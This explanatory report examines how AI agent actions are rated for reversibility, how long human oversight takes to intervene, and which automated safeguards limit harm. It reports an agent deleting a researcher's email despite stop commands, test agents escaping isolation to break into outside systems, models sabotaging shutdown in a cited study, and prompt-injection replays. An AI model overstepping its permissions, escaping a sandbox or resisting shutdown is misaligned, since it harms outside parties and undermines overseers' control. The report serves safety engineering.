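Much of the published work on factories tests model-written programs on simulated plants, or on controllers with no machinery attached. Li and colleagues describe one such test, in which a leading model succeeded in 82.7% of easy cases and 25.1% of hard ones. They also describe a trial at a company that programs industrial robots, where four engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with a coding agent and 14 of 21 without it.

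## How is reversibility rated before an action runs?

An edited file is probably recoverable, but a sent email can't be recalled. A harness has only the moment between the model's tool call and its execution to make this distinction, so someone has to write down the answers in advance, or at least rules for finding them. Several research groups published such rules in 2026. They agree about the extremes, such as reading a file or deleting its only copy, but not about much in between.

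The idea is older than tool-using language models. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents with numerical rewards and subtracted a penalty whenever an action put other states of the world out of reach. In its basic form, the penalty compares the current state *c* with the state *b* that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead:

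penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states *s*, and R(c, s) measures how easily the agent can get from *c* to *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. For example, a room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. While all three vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three at once gives a penalty of 7/8 = 0.875. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent can get back to the earlier state gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so the agent has no reason to break fewer vases.

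The agent weighs the penalty against its reward for the task, so it can still take an irreversible step that the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on small grids, and nobody could list every possible state of a company's mailboxes and databases. The newer schemes rate actions rather than states.

### The hints that tools already carry

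MCP lets a tool's provider attach four yes-or-no hints to it. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the hints and the value software should assume if one is missing.

| Hint | Question | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No |
| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite, rather than only add? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
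| Open-world | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | Yes |

A tool without hints therefore counts as dangerous, at least in theory. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started 195 randomly chosen servers and found no hints on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Of the servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on all their tools and 122 had no hints at all.

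*When Neither Side Confirms* traced 41 open-source harnesses and toolkits and found that, by default, a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them. The exceptions were Codex, which uses the hints to decide whether to ask the user, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model. If all 25 applications in the study followed the cautious defaults, the share of destructive tools that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve 82.6% of the tools that had looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, up from 32.5%.

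Hints can also be false. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the standard requires software to treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server.

Even accurate hints can't express compensation, because they have no place for a cancellation fee, a deadline, or the name of the person who can reverse the action. The official Model Context Protocol software kit contrasts destructive updates with "only additive updates", and both an email and a hotel booking add something without deleting anything. A tool's author could therefore honestly mark both as non-destructive and open-world, even if the booking can be cancelled for a small fee and the email contains the whole customer list.

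### A class for actions that someone can make up for

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, add the missing category. They ask what happens when a user changes their mind while the agent is working, and they sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* (I) actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* (R) actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file and deleting it.
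- *Compensable* (K) actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* (X) actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment or the deletion of unique data.

If the new instruction conflicts with a K action, the agent has to compensate for that action, however well it plans. If the instruction conflicts with an X action, the agent can't fully carry out the instruction. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility".

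The paper summarises a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of available tools that are in classes I and R. The shop's agent has ten tools. Going by the paper's examples, searching orders and fetching web pages fall in class I. Marking a message as read, changing an address and changing bank details fit class R. Sending emails, issuing refunds and sending replacement parcels belong in K, and paying suppliers and using the shell belong in X. Five of the ten tools are in I or R, so the ratio is 0.5.

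This number is based on classing the web page tool as harmless, although a page's address can carry customer data to a stranger's server. It is also a share of tools rather than calls. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* with unavoidable costs, which would be half of the shop agent's actions. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a support agent probably searches orders far more often than it pays suppliers.

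In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 carried out simulated jobs such as planning an event, and the user contradicted its first hard-to-undo action immediately afterwards. One version of the agent went back only to the first conflicting action, compensated for it and planned again. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5, and this version averaged 3.07, close to the 3.17 for starting over. It discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

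The ratio itself predicted little about the score, which dropped from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 3.06 at 0.75 but then barely changed (2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25). At the two lowest ratios, an agent that followed the new instruction without undoing anything did at least as well. The tools were simulated, so no real recipient had acted on the first email before the correction arrived.

### Searching for a way back

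*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each state-changing call before it runs. It uses a list, handwritten for each field of business, of which tools can reverse which others. The program first reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It then goes through the proposed actions from last to first and looks up an undo step for each. This produces an *inverse sequence*, a series of calls that should restore the starting state.

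Each undo step gets a score that depends on its tier. Here *w* is the list author's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.

| Tier | What the list records about the action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| T2 | It can be reversed while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool partly makes up for it, at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
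| T4 | It uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | It reaches somebody outside, for example by email | 0 |

The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent plans to add a bag to a reservation and move the passenger to a later flight. Adding the bag is a T2 action with *w* = 0.99, and the reservation is still open, so its undo step scores 0.99. Moving the passenger back would cost a fare difference, which makes the flight change T3. With *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, its undo step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The lower of the two scores is 0.855, so both changes go ahead. With a loss of 0.20, the lower score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block both changes. If the plan also included emailing the passenger a travel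 certificate, the minimum score would be 0.

The weights in this example are invented, but the scores 0.99 and 0.855 did occur. The 979 approved plans had only four different scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), and those that scored 0.81 passed by 0.01.

Taking the minimum has the same problem as in the vase example. A sequence of twenty flight changes, each scored 0.855, still scores 0.855, although undoing all twenty costs twenty times as much as undoing one. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

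Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six mostly small models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised four models' average airline scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all three businesses, scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best airline score without POLAR, did worse with it in all three. The largest loss was 0.24, for gpt-oss-120B at the retailer, where POLAR blocked 150 attempted returns of delivered items and 103 attempted exchanges. Customers may well have wanted those returns, and blocking every irreversible action will stop a shop from doing much of its ordinary business.

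The airline gains may not come from the search. The airline's list has no T1 entries, so a version of POLAR limited to T1 found no way to undo any change and refused almost all of them. In separate runs with one model, this version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit over simply refusing. They also didn't run the inverse sequences, so a high score means only that the list contains an undo route, which may not work.

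### Rating the call as well as the tool

The most detailed scheme is Reversibility Classes, which Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November. It has five levels.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
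| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action qualifies for R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the person or account the agent works for can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS's database would have failed the second requirement because Railway had a usable copy that only Railway could restore.

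The classifier starts from the worst a tool can do, then reads the call's arguments. It checks rules in a fixed order, and the first one that matches can lower the class. For example, a rule can lower the class of a file-editing call that only requests a preview, because that call changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi advise that such a rule should match a form known to be harmless, not just check that alarming words are absent. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, may still run a function that changes data. If the arguments are missing or unfamiliar, the tool keeps its original class. An unrated tool gets R4 unless it has hints from a trusted server.

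A company can also move an action to R1 by saving the earlier state before each call. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. The classifier only checks for confirmation of the save, so the company must make and test the backup itself. Saving the earlier state cannot lower the rating of a disclosure.

A rating can also change during a session. Once the agent has read data, a *session guard* raises to R4 every tool that could send data out, unless the company has approved all the destinations in advance. The guard would raise the shop's web page tool to R4 after the agent had looked up a customer.

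The classes don't depend on an action's size, so a $10 refund gets the same class as a $10,000 refund. Waghmare and Sufi intend them to be used alongside a judgment of severity.

Applying the definitions to five actions shows where the schemes part ways:

| Action | MCP hints | *Revisable by Design* | POLAR | Reversibility Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read-only | I | No entry needed | R0 |
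| Edit a private file that has a saved copy | Destructive | R | T1 or T2 | R1 |
| Book a flight that can be cancelled for a fee | Open-world | K | T3 | R2 |
| Email a customer | Open-world | K | T5 | R4 |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Destructive | X | T4 | R4 |

Zhai and colleagues rate the email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, which may be all a user needs when their plans change. Waghmare and Sufi rate it as irreversible because the recipient already has the information. Each rating suits its purpose, but a company that used the first to decide which emails an agent may send unsupervised would miss the risk of a leak.

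### Do people agree on the ratings?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with AI assistance. They put 333 (62.1%) in R0, 115 (21.5%) in R4, and only 18 in R2. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The definitions and the tools covered differ, but much of the gap between 21.5% and 0.8% probably arises because agents call their harmless tools most often.

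The classifier applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't show whether the ratings are right.

Comparing the ratings with another source is a better test. The researchers converted MCP hints into classes: read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools R4, closed-world destructive tools R3, and the remaining tools R1. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (24.5%) got a different class from the registry's, with 85 rated higher and 33 lower. All 13 of the registry's R2 tools in the comparison differed, because no combination of hints leads to R2. Ten tools that the registry rated R4 carried a read-only hint.

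If a company required approval from R2 upwards, whether it used the hints or the registry would determine if 61 tools needed approval. Of these, 20 would need it only under the registry and 41 only under the hints. Neither source is a proven standard, so these disagreements can't be counted as errors.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the ratings and gave a class to 148. Sufi's class matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. Agreement was good at the ends of the scale, with matches on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable (R1), Sufi kept one in that class. The disagreements were mainly about whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for failures.

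This is weak evidence of how often independent reviewers would agree, which could be more or less often, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the tools. Still, even someone who helped write the definitions kept almost none of the R1 ratings, which allow an agent to change things without asking.

### Restorations that destroyed later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried some of the undo routes on small test files and databases. Many worked as long as nobody else had changed anything in the meantime.

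In the file tests, an agent edited a document and a colleague then added something. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also, in all eight such cases, the colleague's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one. It removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

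The registry rated recording a new version in Git as R1 because a documented command takes the project back by one version. If a colleague has recorded another version since the agent's, that command removes the colleague's version from the project's history and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on the disk. When the agent had recorded a version in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way.

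In SQLite, a widely used database program, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only "before" and "after" would have missed the lost row. For changes to existing rows, the usual rollback command came too late because the tool had already made the change permanent. When the researchers had saved the old value, they could write it back, and a safeguard stopped them from overwriting any newer change to the same row.

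The registry gives closing a browser tab a single rating, R3, although the effect on unsaved text varied by browser and page. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. If the page had stored every keystroke on the computer, the whole draft survived in all three.

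Each test used only two or four sample texts, in situations chosen to expose problems, so the results don't show how often restorations fail in practice. The edits also came one after another, so the tests wouldn't reveal further problems that could arise if a colleague saved a file during a restoration.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To test the ratings in use, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and 949 of them contained planted hostile instructions. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of those.

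| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The five classes caught eleven more attacks than the simple read/write rule, with nine more confirmation requests, but all eleven depend on treating a web page request as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers counted web page requests as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. The read/write rule would presumably catch the same attacks if it also covered web page requests, so the result supports watching that one route more than it supports using five classes.

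Waghmare and Sufi expected fewer interruptions in harmless runs, but report that the data didn't support this. The guard would have asked about roughly one call in five. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a confirmation request, compared with 118 under the read/write rule.

A replay can't show what would have happened after a pause. A user might have approved the attack, or the agent might have found another way to carry it out. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say their evidence doesn't establish that the registry is accurate, that recovery is generally reliable, or that the system reduces harm in real use.

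### Can a tool's name carry a rating?

*The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that "the classification belongs to the tool, not the task". An email is equally hard to take back whatever the agent's reason for sending it. If the rating is attached to the tool, every agent that uses the tool inherits it, and nobody has to debate it again for each new feature.

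This is mostly right for tools that do one thing. It fails for a shell, where the name covers everything from listing files to wiping a disk. The undo tests show that it can also fail for narrow tools, because whether the same call with the same arguments can be undone may depend on whether a colleague has made a change since. Reversibility can also depend on where the action is taken, since Railway's 48-hour undo window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

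Other tools in the session can also change the risk. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the risk of a tool that searches email depends on whether the agent can also send information out. An MCP working group is considering whether servers should be able to set hints while an agent is running, in addition to the fixed hints on each tool.

Each tool name can therefore be assigned its worst-case rating, which the harness can lower when the call and its context justify it. Reversibility Classes treats arguments and saved copies this way. The approach is safe only if the worst case covers everything the tool can do and each reason for lowering the rating has passed a test, preferably one in which someone else has changed the data in the meantime. The worst case for a shell is always R4, so an agent that works mainly through one would need approval for almost every command. Giving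 the agent narrower tools would improve the ratings more than refining the rules would.

Every rating above R0 also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. A shop might rate some card refunds as restorable because a person can cancel them within minutes. But if the bookkeeper looks at refunds only on Fridays, the shop should rate them as compensable at best.

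## How much harm can build up before someone intervenes?

A faulty agent can keep paying refunds until somebody checks them. The damage depends on how quickly losses grow and how long people take to respond.

### The parts of oversight latency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about far larger dangers, describes a possible sequence for any intervention: detect, understand, decide, intervene. For an agent, intervening means ending the run and revoking its credentials.

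Suppose the shop has forgotten to set a daily cap on refunds. After a faulty update, its agent treats every open order as a lost parcel and issues 20 wrong refunds a minute at $50 each.

| Part | What happens in the shop | Minutes | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The owner sees an alert about the falling balance | 4 | $4,000 |
| Understanding | The owner opens the refund list and recognises the agent's work | 3 | $7,000 |
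| Deciding | The owner chooses to stop the agent, though customers are waiting | 1 | $8,000 |
| Stopping the run | The owner logs in and ends the program | 2 | $10,000 |
| Revoking the credentials | The owner cancels the agent's key at Stripe | 3 | $10,000 |

Revoking the key prevents no further refunds here because the refunds end with the run. It would matter if the shop had a second copy of the agent, or if the harness restarted by itself. Stripe checks the key on a separate computer, so ending the run doesn't disable the key, and any program that presents it can still use it. If the shop revokes the key without stopping the run, Stripe refuses new refunds but still completes those it has accepted, and the agent can keep sending emails with another credential.

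Some companies use a service that gives agents short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys. Shutting off that service prevents new tokens, but OpenAI warns that existing ones stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them. OpenAI also recommends checking that any work the agent delegated has stopped.

A good off switch takes effect in sessions already under way. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes one in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that disconnects every user's outside tools at once. Administrators can also block only one group of users or only one tool's write operations. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, advises companies to plan all three options before they need them.

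People can also see a danger, have the means to stop it and still not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an escalator near Boston that trapped a man in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but they are a reason to rehearse emergency stops. OpenAI recommends response drills before a company gives agents broad autonomy.

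### A simple model of the harm

A first estimate of the damage adds what is lost at once to what accumulates afterwards:

harm = immediate loss + rate of further loss × latency

In the refund example, the immediate loss is negligible, but 20 refunds of $50 each add up to $1,000 a minute. The owner loses $10,000 in ten minutes, and intervening a minute sooner saves $1,000.

A cap of ten refunds before a review limits the loss to 10 × $50 = $500. The agent reaches that cap in 30 seconds, faster than most people could respond. If the owner is asleep and nobody responds for ten hours, the loss is still $500. Without the cap, it would be $600,000, or whatever Stripe will pay out before the money runs out. A response time measured on a weekday afternoon is therefore a poor basis for estimating the worst case.

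The model fails when a single call does all the damage. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a faster reaction would not have saved any of it. In such cases, all the harm is in the first term, and latency affects only how soon recovery can start.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) defines risk as the probability that an agent crosses a boundary, times the expected impact, times the expected time until someone contains it. Taken literally, this formula assigns almost no risk to a deletion made in a single call if staff react within seconds, even if the data is permanently lost.

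Harm can also grow faster than linearly. Suppose an error starts in one record and other programs copy it, doubling the number of bad records every minute. There are 32 bad records after five minutes and 1,024 after ten. Halving the response time from ten minutes to five prevents 97% of the harm, compared with 50% in the refund example.

Agents that share what they learn can have a similar effect, because one agent's discovery could save hundreds of others from repeating the work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a security test had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Perez cites an outside investigation which found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

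Other losses level off, because an inbox holds a limited number of emails and a run eventually ends. In the heating example, almost nothing is lost for 28 minutes, and then the whole batch is lost. Before using the formula, a team should therefore sketch how the harm from each action would build up over an hour, a night and a weekend.

### When is a review afterwards enough?

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action at time zero, and someone can restore the earlier state until the undo window closes. That person has to notice the action, understand it, decide what to do, stop the agent so that it doesn't repeat the action, and carry out the repair. A review afterwards can prevent lasting harm only if

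noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping + undoing ≤ undo window

Intervening after an agent acts is enough only if someone can do it in time, on a bad day as well as on average, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Otherwise, the control has to come before the action. That control may be a person's approval, a cap on the agent's actions, or a permission the agent isn't given.

The shop's inventory already contains most of the figures for this comparison.

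| Action | Undo window | When someone would notice | Is a review afterwards enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a spreadsheet | 30 days of backups | When somebody next opens it | Yes, if staff use it every week |
| Send a replacement parcel | Until the courier comes at 4 p.m. | When the warehouse packs it | Yes, if the warehouse checks the order |
| Issue a card refund | Minutes, for some cards | On Friday | No |
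| Change a supplier's bank details | Until the next payment | Weeks later, when the supplier complains | No |
| Send an email | None | When the recipient replies, if ever | No |

Anyone with access can undo a change to a supplier's bank details in a minute, so most schemes would rate the change as easily reversible. It still needs a control beforehand, because the only person likely to notice it is a supplier who hasn't been paid. A parcel can be recalled for a much shorter time, but somebody handles it during that time and could notice a mistake.

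The shop could also review the agent's actions sooner. If the bookkeeper checked the bank details before every payment run, it would be enough to review changes to them after they were made. This wouldn't work for an email that is sent immediately, because no reviewer could stop it in time.

Noticing a problem late may do no harm if a control is in the right place. After a model upgrade in November 2025, an Anthropic agent that helped staff respond to technical failures found the cause of one before any human arrived and, without being told to, asked another agent to write a fix. According to Clinton, staff worked out what had happened from the logs afterwards. The delay did no harm because a person had to review the new code before it could go live.

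Raftari proposes a related test of whether an action can be stopped before it takes effect. A team measures the shortest time an agent takes to cause a harmful effect and compares it with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent, under a realistic workload with several runs at once. If the agent is faster, the system has to pause it before the harmful step. Using the shortest time is sensible because an agent that usually needs an hour may sometimes need a minute.

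### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an agent deleting her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, a program that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat. Hers was running on a Mac mini.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She then let it sort her overfull real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. She believes the larger volume of mail triggered *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her account that the agent lost the instruction to seek approval during compaction.

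The agent began deleting messages in what Yue called a "speedrun". She sent it several commands to stop, but it kept deleting them. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a February 23 post, which PC Gamer reproduces.

She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she killed all the processes on the computer. In screenshots quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a promise made in a conversation can be lost in compaction as easily as the original instruction was.

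Yue noticed the deletions, understood what was happening and decided to stop the agent while it was still deleting. Nearly all of the remaining delay came from stopping the run. She could send the agent commands from her phone, but these were only more text for the model to process, and she had no working way to end its program from there. Perez points out that the program running a model is ordinary software, so people can halt it by ordinary means whatever the model produces.

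Experiments also suggest that chat is a poor channel for a stop command. Perez cites a study of thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In another case he cites, an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. Yue's agent may have failed to take in her messages, so her case isn't evidence of deliberate resistance.

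Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox might have been quicker than running to the computer. Many mail providers let users disconnect an outside program from a phone, though few people would know where to find the setting in an emergency. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, she couldn't have discovered the problem there, but testing the stop command during a long job might have revealed it.

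OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database says it attempted to delete them. If the agent only moved messages to a trash folder like Gmail's, which keeps deleted mail for 30 days, Yue had weeks to restore them. If it erased them permanently, she could lose more emails with every second she took to reach it.

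### Tests that reached real systems

Yue noticed the problem at once but had trouble stopping the agent. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, and Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed the tests later. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it began to review 141,006 test runs on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27.

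The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about 12 to 16 weeks. Notification came four days after the discovery. The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't detected anything themselves.

Anthropic later reported that the review had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its search left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for an outside investigation, by which time the incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no other case of similar severity.

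Anthropic was right to stop the evaluations before it fully understood the incidents, since the decision to stop didn't depend on the explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed and attributed their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

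Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone who checked every few hours could have ended a run partway through, though perhaps not before the first unauthorised access. The runs had finished months before anyone noticed. In the meantime, the affected organisations didn't know they had weaknesses to repair, and Anthropic kept using test environments from the same partner. If Anthropic had discovered the January incident promptly, it might have prevented the later ones.

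According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), nobody looked sooner because the company monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. In general, it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It has since added a classifier, a model that checks actions for attempts to leave a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

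In the OpenAI case, Raftari recounts that monitoring detected suspicious network activity on June 27 but that the evaluation continued. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later, between July 10 and 13. A better detector wouldn't have helped much, because there was already an alert and nobody stopped the evaluation in response.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The software developer Willison lists what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. On July 19, OpenAI traced the activity inside its own systems and began to revoke credentials. The next day, it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face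 credentials it had found during its investigation. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### How quickly can people or software notice?

Most measured response times are far longer than an agent needs to cause harm. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain insider incidents, according to a 2026 Ponemon Institute report that Clinton cites. That figure covers people with legitimate access, but Clinton considers a misaligned agent a comparable threat and wants companies to respond within minutes. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false police tip.

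Many harmful systems are never stopped in time. Perez examined 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database and found no stop in 972 of them, about 80%. Only 32 of the other 241 were stopped by a technical cutoff inside the system. In 35 cases involving agentic systems, a stop was possible but missing, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical.

Those 30 cases include only six software agents, and most of the rest are vehicles and robots. The 80% figure also depends on which cases get reported. Two language models did the first round of coding, and in about 20% of cases they disagreed on whether or how a system was stopped. The study is therefore stronger evidence that built-in stops are rare than it is of how often a company could stop its own agents.

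Software can monitor an agent continuously. In the 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, argued for automated monitoring that flags anomalies as an agent works and either halts the agent or calls a person. According to the report, the need for such monitoring grows with the stakes, with how hard the actions are to reverse, and with what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

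The report warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. Monitoring also needs good records, and a later Partnership on AI report found that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested lightweight monitors that take microseconds per step and are trained only on successful runs. They look for signs that an agent is looping, piling up tool errors or losing track of its goal. Across 2,823 runs, the best monitor detected 71% of failures with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The agents used small or older models, so stronger agents may fail in ways these monitors would miss.

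Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day, of which 20 fail. Its monitor catches about 14 of the 20 failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the healthy runs, which adds 49 alarms. Only about one in five of the 63 alarms is real. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes more than five hours a day, and a real alarm may have to wait behind several false ones, which adds to the latency.

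A correct warning doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports that its pre-deployment test mainly helps teams know when not to intervene. Interrupting an agent can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

Some monitors warn before harm occurs. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If each step takes two seconds, that is about seven seconds of warning. Software can block a tool call in that time, but a person would barely have opened the alert. Even the median Claude Code turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, ends before most people have looked up from other work.

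## Which safeguards work without asking a person?

Software can react within the few seconds an agent needs to cause harm. A company can use it to delay a commit point until a check passes, or to make an action's effect smaller or easier to undo, without requiring a person to approve each action.

### Working on a copy

An agent can't damage the original files if it has access only to a copy. The harness makes an *isolated working copy* of a project, and the agent edits files and runs programs there. A separate program then compares the copy with the original, and transfers the changes if the tests pass or deletes the copy if they fail. The transfer is the only commit point, whereas otherwise every edit would be one.

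The delay depends on how much the harness copies. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) timed the installation of a software package in a 250-megabyte project. Copying the project first raised the average from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or 39%, though the paper reports 14.5%. *Sandlock* (2026) stores only the files that change, and added about 5 milliseconds to startup time in a preliminary test. Saving running programs along with the files takes longer. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured about 1.1 seconds per saved state with E2B, a system that gives agents isolated computers, and 0.8 seconds with CubeSandbox, a similar system.

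Having an agent work on a copy protects only what was copied. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it used a token it had found to delete the live database. An isolated copy therefore also needs restricted network access and must contain no real credentials. Copying the agent's changes back to the original can also cause damage if it overwrites something a colleague has changed in the meantime.

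*Drafts* apply the same idea to messages. The agent puts an email in a queue, and ordinary code sends it only if, say, the address matches the order and there is no attachment. For commands, some tools offer a *dry run*, which reports what would change without changing anything. A rule can then block any cleanup that would delete more than 50 files. A dry run prevents mistakes only if a rule or person acts on its report, and the report may be out of date by the time the real command runs.

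### Delaying the effect

Soft deletion usually marks a record as deleted, and anyone with access can remove the mark until a scheduled program erases the record. This fails if the agent can also erase marked records or delete data by a route that skips the marking, as happened at Railway. Marked data also stays on the server, which is a problem if a customer has asked the company to erase it.

A *cancel period* similarly delays payments and messages. The harness queues each action with a release time, and a separate program carries it out at that time unless someone has cancelled it.

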